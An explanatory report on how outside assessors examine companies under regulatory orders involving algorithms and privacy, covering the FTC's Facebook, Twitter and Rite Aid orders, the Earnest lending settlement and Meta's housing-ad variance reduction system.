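# Independent assessment of AI systems under regulatory orders: who assesses, with what access and to what standard

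## What an ordered assessment is

An ordered assessment is an outside party's examination of a company, required by a regulator or court. The requirement comes from either a regulator's formal demand to the company or an enforcement order, which is a binding command to a named company that a court or regulator issues or approves after an alleged violation of law. In cases involving AI, the problem usually arises in a system already in use. For example, a lender's scoring model rejects people it should have approved, or a shop's cameras wrongly identify customers as thieves, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company promises to do better, but its system will keep changing with new data and new versions, so someone has to keep checking in later years that the company is keeping its promise.

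Regulators have few people for this. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, sent in April 2026, requests 583 full-time positions for all of its consumer protection work, from new investigations and lawsuits to public education. In fiscal year 2025, the agency reviewed compliance with its existing orders in more than 360 matters, involving about 1,700 defendants. That is roughly three defendants per requested position, not counting new cases, so staff have little time to spend months on one company's model.

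An outside assessor adds time and specialist skill, at the company's expense. The best-known precedent among the US states is the National Mortgage Settlement of 2012, which did not involve AI. The five largest US banks promised 49 states and the federal government to follow more than 300 standards for handling home loans. Joseph Smith, North Carolina's banking commissioner, became the monitor for three and a half years and hired what he called "a small army of professionals", whom the banks paid. *Compliance Monitoring and State Attorney General Investigations*, a May 2018 article from the National Association of Attorneys General, gives this history and explains how such arrangements work.

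An ordered assessment involves the authority that enforces the order, the company, and the assessor. "Assessor" is the general word for the outside party, which orders may also call an auditor (as in Meta's 2026 settlement with the states), reviewer, skilled person or technical committee. Strictly, a monitor is an outside party who follows compliance continuously and reports to a court or regulator, while other assessors examine a fixed period and then leave. The company normally hires and pays the assessor, but the assessor owes it no duty of loyalty. Under guidelines from both the US Department of Justice and the American Bar Association, a monitor is also independent of the government. If the monitor is a lawyer, neither the company nor the government is their client.

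### How an order arises, and what a breach costs

The FTC's (2025) overview of its powers describes the usual sequence. Staff first investigate, and can compel documents and testimony. If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they may issue a complaint. A company that contests the complaint goes before an administrative law judge in a trial-type hearing, and can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court of appeals. A company that settles signs a consent agreement without admitting liability and gives up judicial review. The FTC puts the proposed order out for public comment, normally for thirty days, and then decides whether to make it final. The FTC can also seek an injunction directly from a federal court.

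Villafranco and deLorimier (2026), writing for the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, describe a shift over the past 20 to 30 years from contested cease-and-desist orders to consent orders. A consent judgment is one whose terms the parties negotiate and a court enters. When a case settles, the company's lawyers help decide who will assess the company, how often and against what standard. Usually no judge has ruled on the underlying accusations, so they remain unproven.

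The penalty for breaching an order depends on who issued it. If a company violates a final FTC order, a federal court can impose a civil penalty for each violation and issue injunctions. *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), puts the maximum at $53,088 per violation for penalties assessed after January 17, 2025. The total depends on how the court counts violations. One missed test might cost $53,088, but if a court treated each of 10,000 wrongly scored applicants as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $531 million. If a court issued the order itself, disobeying it is contempt of court, and the judge can fine the company or apply pressure until it complies.

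The authority may also get the order changed. In 2015, 39 states and the District of Columbia settled with Education Management Corporation, a for-profit college company. The consent judgment let the attorneys general extend the outside administrator's term by up to two years if the company fell short of "substantial compliance", though the company could challenge the extension in court. Companies ask for changes too. X Corp., formerly Twitter, petitioned the FTC on May 15, 2026 to set aside or modify its 2022 privacy order, according to Budington (2026), *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*. The post was written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the petition. Sometimes the parties dispute which body has authority over a settlement. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports a Meta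 lawyer's argument that a federal court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the company's $5 billion privacy settlement of 2020.

An unfavorable report does not automatically lead to any of these consequences. The assessor reports, the authority decides whether to act, and if the company resists, a court generally decides whether the company broke the order.

### The clauses of an order

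An order that requires an assessment has to settle who does it and how. The relevant clauses cover selection, scope, access, criteria, reporting, correction, payment and duration, though many orders leave one or more of these vague.

Selection depends partly on who proposes the candidates. In federal criminal cases, Justice Department guidance has the company propose at least three, and a committee of officials chooses among them. State attorneys general have had no formal procedure. They have taken the lead in proposing someone during settlement talks and then named that person in the settlement. The American Bar Association's 2015 standards call for expertise in the industry and the subject, and exclude former government employees who worked on the case. Both the standards and the federal guidance bar a monitor from forming ties with the company for at least a year after the job ends.

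The scope clause sets what the assessor examines. Under federal guidance, a monitor's job is to reduce the risk that the misconduct recurs, not to investigate what happened in the past. The clause needs close reading when AI systems are involved, because an order may cover a whole privacy or security programme in which the algorithm is one small part, or may leave the algorithm out. Criteria are the stated requirements against which the assessor judges the company. They can be as specific as a numerical target or as loose as a duty to have "reasonable" safeguards, and a loose criterion leaves much of the decision to the assessor.

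Access clauses commonly give the assessor access to the information and employees that the job reasonably requires. After consulting both sides, the assessor draws up a work plan that sets out much of the practical detail. At this stage in the state settlements, the parties often weighed the costs and benefits of particular tools, such as mystery shoppers and software that searches recordings of marketing calls.

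Reports go to the authority, the court or both, and the order should state whether the public sees them. Smith had to show draft reports to the banks and invite their written comments before filing the final versions with the court and posting them online. The Education Management administrator wrote one public and one non-public report. Both settlements let the company mark material as confidential and gave it about ten days to go to court if the government concluded that the law required disclosure. If the assessor finds a material gap or weakness (a failing serious enough that the order requires someone to report and correct it), the correction clause typically requires the company to write a corrective action plan with deadlines, and someone to check that it worked.

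The company pays for the assessments. Bridegan and Karman (2026), lawyers who advise companies, write in *You Settled With the FTC; Now Comes a 20-Year Consent Decree* that the assessments the FTC requires every two years are widely regarded as the largest single cost of its orders, but they give no figures. Smith's term was three and a half years, whereas FTC orders have run for twenty years by default since 1995. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has told staff to re-examine that default and has suggested that the length should depend on how serious the conduct was and how likely it is to recur.

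### Assertions, evidence and access to the model

Two assessors working under identical clauses can produce conclusions of very different worth. Assurance is how much confidence a conclusion is meant to give, and it depends on the evidence behind the conclusion. A management assertion, the company's own statement that a control exists or works, provides little assurance. An assessor who only interviews executives and reads the policy manual has collected assertions, and needs to check a sample of actual decisions to get evidence of whether staff followed the manual. Bridegan and Karman stress that assessors under FTC orders must do their own testing, sampling and fact-gathering, and may not simply rely on what management tells them. That requirement does not establish how far assessors have done so in practice.

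With an AI model, the evidence also depends on how much of the system the assessor can reach. With black-box access, the assessor can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. For example, the assessor of a credit model could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's college and compare the scores. White-box access lets the assessor inspect the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a particular input). In a simple scorecard, the assessor could then read how many points the college is worth instead of inferring it from the scores. The weights of a large neural network are much harder to interpret. Neither form of access includes the records of real applicants, which the assessor needs to tell how the model has affected actual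 groups of people.

### Three arrangements that look similar

Some statutes require an audit of every firm that uses a certain kind of system, even if no one has accused the firm of anything. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has compared the tool's selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity within the past year. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the city does not approve auditors and that the law itself requires no specific action after a bad result. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a note from the law firm DLA Piper.

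Evaluations that a company invites also differ from ordered assessments. An AI developer may ask an outside laboratory to test a model before release. However good the laboratory's work is, the developer decides what to show it and on what terms, and if the developer ends the arrangement, it breaches at most a contract.

The arrangement most similar to an ordered independent assessment is an order under which the company tests itself. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a settlement of this kind with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used algorithmic models to decide who got a loan and at what rate. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The full terms are in the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement that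 took the place of a court order, as DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) notes. The agreement still binds Earnest, because the Superior Court for Suffolk County can enforce or modify it.

The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing student loans scored applicants partly on their college's "cohort default rate", the average rate at which borrowers from that institution default. This input allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones until Earnest dropped it in September 2017. Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card before Earnest considered their ability to repay. Earnest had also failed to test its models for disparate impact, the legal term for when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others. Staff who rejected an applicant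 picked the reason from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu omitted factors the model had used, so some people received a wrong explanation.

Another allegation shows the difference between having a policy and having evidence that it was followed. Earnest's written policy required its compliance officer to receive a certificate that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules, but the officer allegedly never received one. An assessor would have discovered this by asking for the certificates, but not by reading the policy alone. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation.

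Under the settlement, Earnest must run fair-lending tests on its lending models and automatic rejection rules every year, and again after trigger events, which may include a new model or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of each model's training data, parameters and test results, and it may no longer use the cohort default rate or a school's rank as an input. Earnest had 180 days to review its own compliance, then 90 days to correct what it found and a further 60 to report to the attorney general. It must then report annually for three years. The settlement allows Earnest to hire an outside party to help with the review but does not require it to. If Earnest hires one, it must tell the attorney general whom it hired and for what.

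The attorney general can demand further reports and raw data on Massachusetts consumers. Before going to court over a suspected breach, her office must notify Earnest, allow ten days for a reply and meet the company within two weeks of the notice. The state can therefore check Earnest's compliance, but it starts from the company's own account and would have to do any independent testing of the data. The settlement also sets no numerical threshold for passing or failing a test.

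### Arguments for and against monitors

The National Association of Attorneys General article bases its case for an outside monitor largely on resources. The Tobacco Master Settlement of 1998 had no monitor of this kind, and twenty years later almost every attorney general's office still had at least one lawyer responsible for enforcing it. A monitor moves that cost to the company, provides continuity and can hire specialists. The company also benefits if accepting a monitor lets it avoid a prosecution or a long lawsuit. The article concludes that monitors have made the big multistate settlements work, but it does not compare them with settlements that had no monitor. Robert Cooper, a former Tennessee attorney general who co-wrote the article, had served as a monitor himself.

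Most of the objections to monitors are in the article's endnotes. One is favouritism. Chris Christie, then a federal prosecutor, approved an 18-month monitoring contract worth $52 million for John Ashcroft, his former boss, and in 2008 the outcry led the Justice Department to write its first rules on choosing monitors. Another objection concerns cost and expertise. Hui Chen, formerly the department's compliance expert, proposed using civil servants as monitors to avoid excessive billing and let the government build up experience. A monitor's mandate can also be too narrow to judge whether the reforms work, or so broad that it takes in matters that have little to do with them.

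Monitoring can also fail to change the company. The medical device maker Biomet had a monitor under a 2012 agreement with federal prosecutors, who had put off charges on certain conditions. The agreement was extended, but when it ended in 2016 the monitor still could not certify that Biomet had complied. In 2017, after further violations of the law against bribing foreign officials, Biomet accepted a new agreement with three more years of monitoring. The monitor seems to have done the job honestly, since it never certified compliance, but this did not make Biomet comply.

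## Federal Trade Commission orders: Facebook, Twitter and Rite Aid

The FTC's orders against Facebook (now Meta), Twitter (now X) and Rite Aid show how its two-yearly assessments developed and how much the early ones missed. None of the orders requires an outsider to examine an AI model. The Facebook and Twitter assessors examine programmes for protecting personal information, so they consider algorithms mainly where these use that information. Rite Aid's order arose largely from faulty facial recognition, but the outside assessor examines only the company's information security.

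### Facebook's 2012 order and PwC's reports

The FTC accused Facebook of misleading users about who could see their information. It alleged that a user could restrict a profile to "Only Friends", but any app that one of those friends used could still collect the user's birthday, hometown, photos and other details. Facebook denied the allegations and settled. The complaint and order appear in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, the agency's official record.

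Part IV of the order required a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and protect users' information. Part V required an outside assessment of that programme, first after 180 days and then every two years for twenty years. Facebook chose the assessor, who needed at least three years' experience in privacy and the approval of a senior FTC enforcement official. Each report had to list Facebook's privacy controls and explain how they suited the company and met the order's requirements. It also had to certify that the controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected.

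That last item is odd because it requires the assessor to certify that the controls are working but does not specify what to write if they aren't. Part V also did not require Facebook to tell the assessor about data misuse it already knew about. Facebook had to send the FTC the first report but could keep later ones on file unless the agency asked for them.

The FTC made the assessments sound tougher in public than in the order, which never calls them audits. The commissioners promised "privacy audits" in their statement on the final order, and the FTC (2012) used the same term in a letter to a member of the public who wanted Facebook fined.

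Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. In the cover letter to the first report, Facebook (2013) told the FTC that thirteen PwC staff had spent fifteen weeks at its headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. PwC gave its opinion on Facebook's own assertion that it had an effective privacy programme "based on Company-specific criteria". It examined evidence "on a test basis" and agreed with the assertion. It disclaimed responsibility for whether Facebook complied with privacy law.

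Facebook (2015) gives some idea of the criteria, describing the programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. FTC staff read the reports and questioned their scope, at least on acquisitions. They asked how PwC's second report covered the companies that Facebook had bought. PwC replied in 2015 that its assessment excluded affiliates operating independently, although it did test any Facebook controls that they used. Staff asked again about the third report in 2017.

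The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with a personality quiz app on Facebook that collected data from the people who installed it and from their friends, a practice much like the one described in the 2012 complaint. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data, which covered as many as 87 million users. Facebook testified that it learned of the misuse in 2015, according to 9to5Mac, a technology news site.

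PwC's third report, which covered February 2015 to February 2017, was again favourable. That period included most of the year in which Facebook found out about Cambridge Analytica. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, obtained a redacted copy of the report after the scandal broke, and EPIC (2018) quoted its conclusion that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". 9to5Mac could not establish whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, or whether it was required to.

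PwC's favourable report may well have been accurate on its own terms, because PwC was giving an opinion on whether a set of controls that Facebook had chosen had operated as described. If none of those 61 controls tracked what an app developer did with data after collecting it, they could all have worked perfectly while a developer passed the data to someone else. Facebook's 2013 letter lists safeguards for app developers among the programme's features, so the programme covered apps at least partly. It is unclear how closely this explanation matches what happened, because the FTC published the reports with heavy redactions.

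Despite the favourable reports, the government sued Facebook in 2019 for violating the 2012 order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists three alleged violations. One was failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, even though PwC had given the programme a favourable opinion. Facebook settled, so no court decided whether the government or PwC was right.

### Why an assessment is not an audit

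Chris Hoofnagle, a law scholar at Berkeley, had criticised these reports before the scandal in a 2016 article, *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments*. Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments* reprints the abstract. He argues that the largest companies are too rich for ordinary fines to matter, so agencies resort to monitoring them. He objects that in an assessment the client defines the standard and the accountant certifies that the client meets it, whereas an auditor applies a standard that someone else has set. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, draws the same distinction and adds that PwC appeared to concede the point to *The New York Times*.

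The most detailed critique is *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), by Megan Gray, who had worked at the FTC. She explains that Facebook and Google both chose an attestation, in which an accountant gives an opinion on management's assertions. Accountants class an attestation as a type of audit, which helps to explain the confusion over names. In the worst case the reasoning is circular, because the assessor certifies that the company's programme is reasonable by relying on management's assertion that it is.

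Gray cites a security expert's example of how an assessment differs from an audit. To check a company's control over who can log in, an assessor looks for a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak one. Another expert she quotes compares a company under attestation to a high jumper who designs his own bar, with the certifier confirming only that he cleared it.

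Google's privacy programme, under a similar order of 2011, was held to a low standard. Gray counted seven points in that standard, such as having a written privacy programme and having employees who worked on it. The public version of one Google report was 22 pages long, which Hoofnagle thought far too short to cover all of the company's products. Google's first report covered a period in which the FTC was investigating the company over tracking users of Apple's Safari browser, but the published text does not mention the investigation. Gray also found no sign that the assessors had mapped where personal data went inside the companies, and she thought it practically impossible to judge compliance with any standard without doing so.

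Gray worked from redacted copies and could not see the contracts between the companies and PwC. Her charge that assessors relied on assertions is therefore harder to prove than her charge about the criteria, which PwC itself described as company-specific in its opinion. PwC reported inspecting documents and testing controls at Facebook, but the redactions hide how thorough the tests were.

Gray thought the FTC could keep using attestations. She argued that one with enough detail "will look very much like an audit" and that the agency could send a poor report back for revision. The FTC had already tightened its order against Upromise, a company that helps families save for college. In 2017 it accused Upromise of violating an earlier order, partly by submitting assessments that were too narrow. The new order gave the FTC the power to approve the scope and design of each assessment as well as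 the assessor. Gray also suggested making boards of directors responsible for the assessments and having the FTC hire and direct the assessors itself, at the company's expense.

In a 2015 case against LifeLock, an identity-protection company, FTC Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented on the ground that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. If the FTC took that view, a weak assessment would be worse than none, because it would give the company a defence. William Kovacic, a former commissioner, blamed the problem on underfunding, telling the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

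### What the 2020 order changed

Facebook paid $5 billion to settle the 2019 case. The settlement also replaced the 2012 order with a much longer one, which took effect in April 2020 and is attached to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019).

| Clause | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the assessor | Facebook selects; an FTC official approves | Facebook selects; the board's privacy committee and an FTC official approve |
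| Removing the assessor | No clause | Requires a majority vote of the committee |
| Task of the report | Certify that the controls are effective | Determine whether the programme exists, assess each part of it, and identify gaps or weaknesses |
| Evidence | Procedures "generally accepted in the profession" | The same, and the report must identify its evidence and explain why it is sufficient |
| Management assertions | No limit | No finding may rely "primarily" on them |
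| What Facebook must tell the assessor | No clause | All material facts, and all relevant material that is not privileged |
| Delivery to the FTC | First report automatically, later ones on request | Every report, within ten days of completion |

The 2012 order already required the FTC to approve the assessor. It also required the assessor to have at least three years' experience, while the 2020 order sets no minimum. The larger change is to the assessor's task. The 2012 order asked for a certificate, which was hard to reconcile with a report of serious failings. Under the 2020 order, an assessor can report such failings and still meet the order's terms.

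The limit on management assertions only partly addresses the complaint about circular reasoning. The word "primarily" allows some reliance on what management says, and the order does not define how much is too much. The assessor signs a statement that it stayed within the limit. The FTC can check this because the assessor must keep all documents for five years and hand them over within ten days of a request. The assessor cannot refuse on the grounds of trade secrets or legal privilege.

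Another clause covers events like Cambridge Analytica. If Facebook confirms that an outside app or company has obtained or used the data of 500 or more users in breach of Facebook's terms, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within thirty days. If that clause had been in force in 2015, PwC should have learned of the quiz app well before it signed its third report. The 2020 order also names WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014, as part of the company that the assessor examines.

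The other main addition is a privacy committee of independent directors on the board. It meets the assessor at least every quarter, partly without management present. After each two-yearly report, management must show the committee how it plans to fix any problems. The assessor clauses do not require Facebook to send that plan to the FTC. Gray had pointed to a stricter model from 2016, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the payments company Dwolla to submit its plan for approval together with the audit report.

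Mark Zuckerberg must also certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order. A false certification could expose him personally to civil and criminal penalties, according to the commissioners' majority statement (FTC, 2019). He may rely on his own knowledge, certifications from staff, and certain internal summaries and incident reports, but the order does not list the outside assessor's report among these sources.

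Part VII now sets out in some detail what the programme must contain, such as a privacy review before every new or modified product and yearly testing of safeguards. This partly gives the assessor the kind of outside standard Hoofnagle wanted, but Facebook still identifies the risks and designs the safeguards, so it sets part of the standard itself.

The order's most specific terms on AI concern facial recognition. Facebook had to get users' consent before creating a template of their face, the data its software uses to predict whether that person is in a picture. The assessor can therefore check whether Facebook asked for consent. The order does not require anyone to test how accurately the software recognises people, or whether it does worse with some groups than with others.

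### An assessor's findings in use

The consulting firm Protiviti wrote the first report under the new order, covering six months to April 2021. The news service MLex obtained parts of it under the Freedom of Information Act (Swift, 2021, *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*). Protiviti called the programme "logical and appropriately comprehensive" and credited Facebook with large investments in it, but also found gaps and weaknesses showing that "substantial additional work is required". PwC's public conclusions contained no such criticism, so the new clause seems to have produced a more candid report.

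Redactions in the 230-page report make it difficult to judge the assessment further. The FTC blacked out the explanation of the gaps, the method for testing outside apps and the number of documents Protiviti had reviewed. Meta said the FTC had decided on the redactions, with input from itself and Protiviti, to protect confidential business information. Alan Butler, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected to the order itself. In his view, Facebook still wrote its own rules, and its business still depended on collecting data about what people did online.

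In May 2023 the FTC used the findings to seek a stricter order. By law it can reopen an order if it believes that changed conditions or the public interest require it, and the company must then show why the agency should not make the change. The FTC claimed that the "sheer number of total gaps and weaknesses" created substantial risks to the public, as quoted by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2023). It based this claim on its staff's investigation as well as the assessor's work. The public could not check the claim because the FTC had redacted the details here too.

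The proposal would have barred Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, including by using it to train or improve algorithms. Meta also could not have released a new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied with the order and had no material gaps or weaknesses. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, a law firm's commentary, singled out this term as remarkable. The assessor's findings had previously only informed the FTC, but under this term a finding would have been enough to hold up a launch. I expect this would have put far more pressure on the assessor, whom Meta would still have selected and paid.

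The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objected that the FTC was relying on old evidence. Protiviti wrote its report when the programme was new, as the first in a series due every two years, and the next was due within months. The criticism of the timing seems fair, because a first report finding that more work is needed is weak evidence that the work was never done. The criticism has less force against the FTC staff's own investigation, whose contents are largely secret.

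Meta went to court, and the argument since then has been about who may change the order. The main steps were these:

- In November 2023 Judge Timothy Kelly, in Washington, declined to stop the FTC, as reported in The Record's *Judge*. He held that he lacked jurisdiction.
- In March 2024 an appeals court refused to pause the FTC's proceeding while Meta pursued five constitutional challenges. It found that none was likely to succeed, Mehrotra (2024) reported.
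- In January 2025 the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025) rejected Meta's argument that the agency cannot modify an order to which a company has consented. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed on several points, including that one. He is now the agency's chairman.
- In May 2025 the appeals court ruled that Kelly did have jurisdiction, because of a provision in the court's own order approving the settlement. MLex's *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025) summarises the ruling.

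The case then returned to Kelly, and Meta renewed its motion to stop the FTC. In April 2026 the government replied that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, subject to later review by an appeals court (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt*, 2026). Meta still argues that only the court can change the settlement, Law360 reported. The latest reports, from 2026, show no final ruling, and the 2020 terms remain in place.

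More than five years after Protiviti reported, its findings have not changed the order, and no court has considered whether the gaps were serious enough to justify a change. The findings may have led Meta to improve its programme, since management had to answer to the board committee about them, but there is little public evidence either way.

### Twitter and Ernst & Young

Assessors can be too close to the company that pays them, but they can also come under pressure from the regulator. X accused the FTC of applying such pressure in 2023.

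Twitter had been under an FTC order since 2011, after hackers gained control of accounts. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million over new government allegations that it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to target advertising. The FTC issued a stricter order that required a privacy and information security programme and regular outside assessments of that programme. The assessments did not cover the accuracy or fairness of the algorithm that ranks posts.

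Twitter engaged the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed much of its staff, and the executives in charge of privacy, security and compliance resigned within weeks. Ernst & Young withdrew in early 2023 without completing an assessment. FTC staff were investigating whether Twitter was still complying, and they later questioned David Roque, the partner who had led Ernst & Young's work, under oath.

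X relied on Roque's testimony when it asked a federal court in San Francisco that July to end or modify the order. Roque had said he felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome of the assessment before it had begun. X argued that FTC staff had made clear they expected a negative report, and that this tainted the whole investigation. X also asked the court to block the FTC from questioning Musk.

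The Justice Department responded on the FTC's behalf in September. It denied that FTC staff had dictated a result and said the staff had good reason to insist on a rigorous assessment. Former employees had testified that the departures left nobody in charge of many of the programme's controls.

Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson denied X's motion in November 2023 because the order X wanted to change was the FTC's administrative order, not the court's own, and he had no power to end or modify it. His ruling left the accusation about Ernst & Young undecided. Eighteen months later, the appeals court in Washington took a different view of jurisdiction in Meta's case, which leaves some doubt about where a company should bring such a complaint. X took its request to the FTC itself in the May 2026 petition.

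It is hard to tell from the public record whether FTC staff went too far. A regulator has good reason to tell an assessor what to examine when the company has just lost its privacy and security leaders. In 2018, Gray had recommended that the FTC write to assessors in advance with specific concerns and expectations. Telling an assessor what to conclude would be improper, but a firm might well take a strongly worded list of concerns as a hint about the conclusion. If staff put such instructions in writing and copied the company, a court could at least see what they said. Roque's testimony is evidence of how the conversations felt to one participant, and he was better placed to judge them than X, which had its own reasons to attack the order.

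### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The FTC announced its settlement with Rite Aid in December 2023. According to the complaint, the chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Two contractors helped it build a database of tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality. Some came from employees' phones or news stories. When the software found a match, it alerted staff, who followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police.

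The system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched a customer with someone whose suspected offence took place thousands of miles away, or flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. False matches were more likely in stores where the largest group in the community was Black or Asian than in stores where it was White.

Simple tests could have revealed much of this. Rite Aid allegedly did not test the software's accuracy before using it, or ask either vendor whether anyone else had. The company did not track the rate of false matches once the system was running. A later version let employees report bad matches and required them to, but Rite Aid did not make sure they did.

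The order bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and to tell its contractors to do the same. If it uses another automated biometric system for security or surveillance, such as one that identifies people by their voice, it must notify the people it enrols in the database, investigate complaints and stop using the system if it cannot control the risks.

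The order makes Rite Aid itself responsible for testing such systems. The company must test a system's accuracy before deploying it and at least once a year afterwards, and must examine whether errors fall more heavily on some groups, such as people of a particular race or sex. No outside party has to repeat the tests or confirm the results. The independent assessments cover the information security programme, which protects personal data from theft and misuse. An assessor could find that Rite Aid stored its photographs of suspects securely without having to check whether the software matched them to the right people.

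This division probably reflects the two sets of charges. Rite Aid was already under a 2010 order on data security, and the FTC accused it of breaking that order by failing to supervise its service providers. The company had allegedly carried out many security checks of those providers orally and had no documentation of them, even for some providers it considered high-risk. The security programme and its outside assessor address that charge. For facial recognition, the FTC relied on the ban and on testing by the company, although its complaint alleged that the company had not tested its system for years.

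Rite Aid was in bankruptcy when it settled, so the order needed approval from the bankruptcy court as well as from a federal district court. The company emerged from bankruptcy in September 2024, filed again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October. The ban on facial recognition would have ended in late 2028 at the earliest, so nobody will learn from this case whether self-testing would have been enough to control a new system.

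No FTC order of 2025 or 2026 appears to require an outside assessment of an AI product. The closest are orders about advertising claims. IntelliVision had claimed that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. An order made final in January 2025 requires it to have competent and reliable testing behind any such claim, but no independent assessor has to review the tests. Another 2025 order deals similarly with Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate, although it was only 53 percent accurate on general text, according to the FTC. A 2025 order does require the web-hosting company GoDaddy to have an outside assessment every two years, but of its information security.

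## Meta's housing advertisements: a reviewer checking numerical targets

In June 2022 the US Justice Department settled a case against Meta on terms the FTC had not used against Facebook, Twitter or Rite Aid. An outside reviewer would use numerical targets to check the results of one algorithm, the one that decides who sees housing advertisements. The targets and several of the reviewer's reports are public. Four academics have also tested the system from outside, so their findings can be compared with the reports.

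### The claim and the settlement

The case began in August 2018 as an administrative complaint at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. The department charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, and Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge. The Justice Department and the company then agreed to put off the lawsuit while they negotiated. The government filed its complaint and the settlement together on June 21, 2022, and Judge John Koeltl in New York entered the settlement as a final judgment six days later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, calls the case the first federal lawsuit over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing advertising.

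The U.S. Department of Justice challenged three parts of Meta's advertising system. It alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by traits that the Act protects. Meta also allegedly offered a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, partly by using those traits. Its delivery algorithms then allegedly used the traits to help choose which members of the advertiser's audience would see the ad. Delivery can skew who sees an ad even if the advertiser has done nothing wrong. A landlord might target every adult in a city, but Meta's software is more likely to show the ad to people it predicts will respond, and those predictions can differ by sex or race. The department alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

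Meta denied liability. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, and agreed to stop using the customer-matching tool for housing ads. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the audience that sees a housing ad more like the audience that could have seen it.

The settlement did not specify how much closer. The parties had until mid-December 2022 to agree on targets, and if they failed, the whole settlement would become void at the end of the year. While Meta worked on its proposal, it had to show the government its latest tests every month. The two sides agreed on January 9, 2023, after the court gave them a short extension. They negotiated the targets drawing on Meta's own tests of what its system could do, and the court filing that announced the targets gives no reason for choosing these figures over stricter ones.

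### How the system adjusts an ad's audience

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) bases the VRS's baseline on the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has received at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they received in that time. If the audience is 50 men who each received 100 ads and 50 women who each received 300, women are half of the people but 75% of the baseline. This weighting lets Meta compare the housing ad with its ordinary traffic, but the baseline also reflects any difference in how heavily each group uses the platform.

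The actual audience is everyone in the eligible audience who has been shown the housing ad at least once. But the comparison uses impressions, meaning displays of the ad, so a person who is shown the ad five times counts five times.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It has no record of their race or ethnicity, so it estimates these using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and ZIP code with census statistics. Someone who lives in a mainly Hispanic area and has a surname held mainly by Hispanic people would get a high probability of being Hispanic. Meta assigns people to groups using a 50% threshold, then adds random noise to each group's total. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it hard to infer one person's estimate from the totals.

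*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the VRS acts on the result through Meta's ad auctions. Whenever Meta can show a user an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete on their "total value", which is the bid times the estimated action rate, plus a quality score. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. The VRS multiplies the bid by a factor that makes the ad more or less likely to win.

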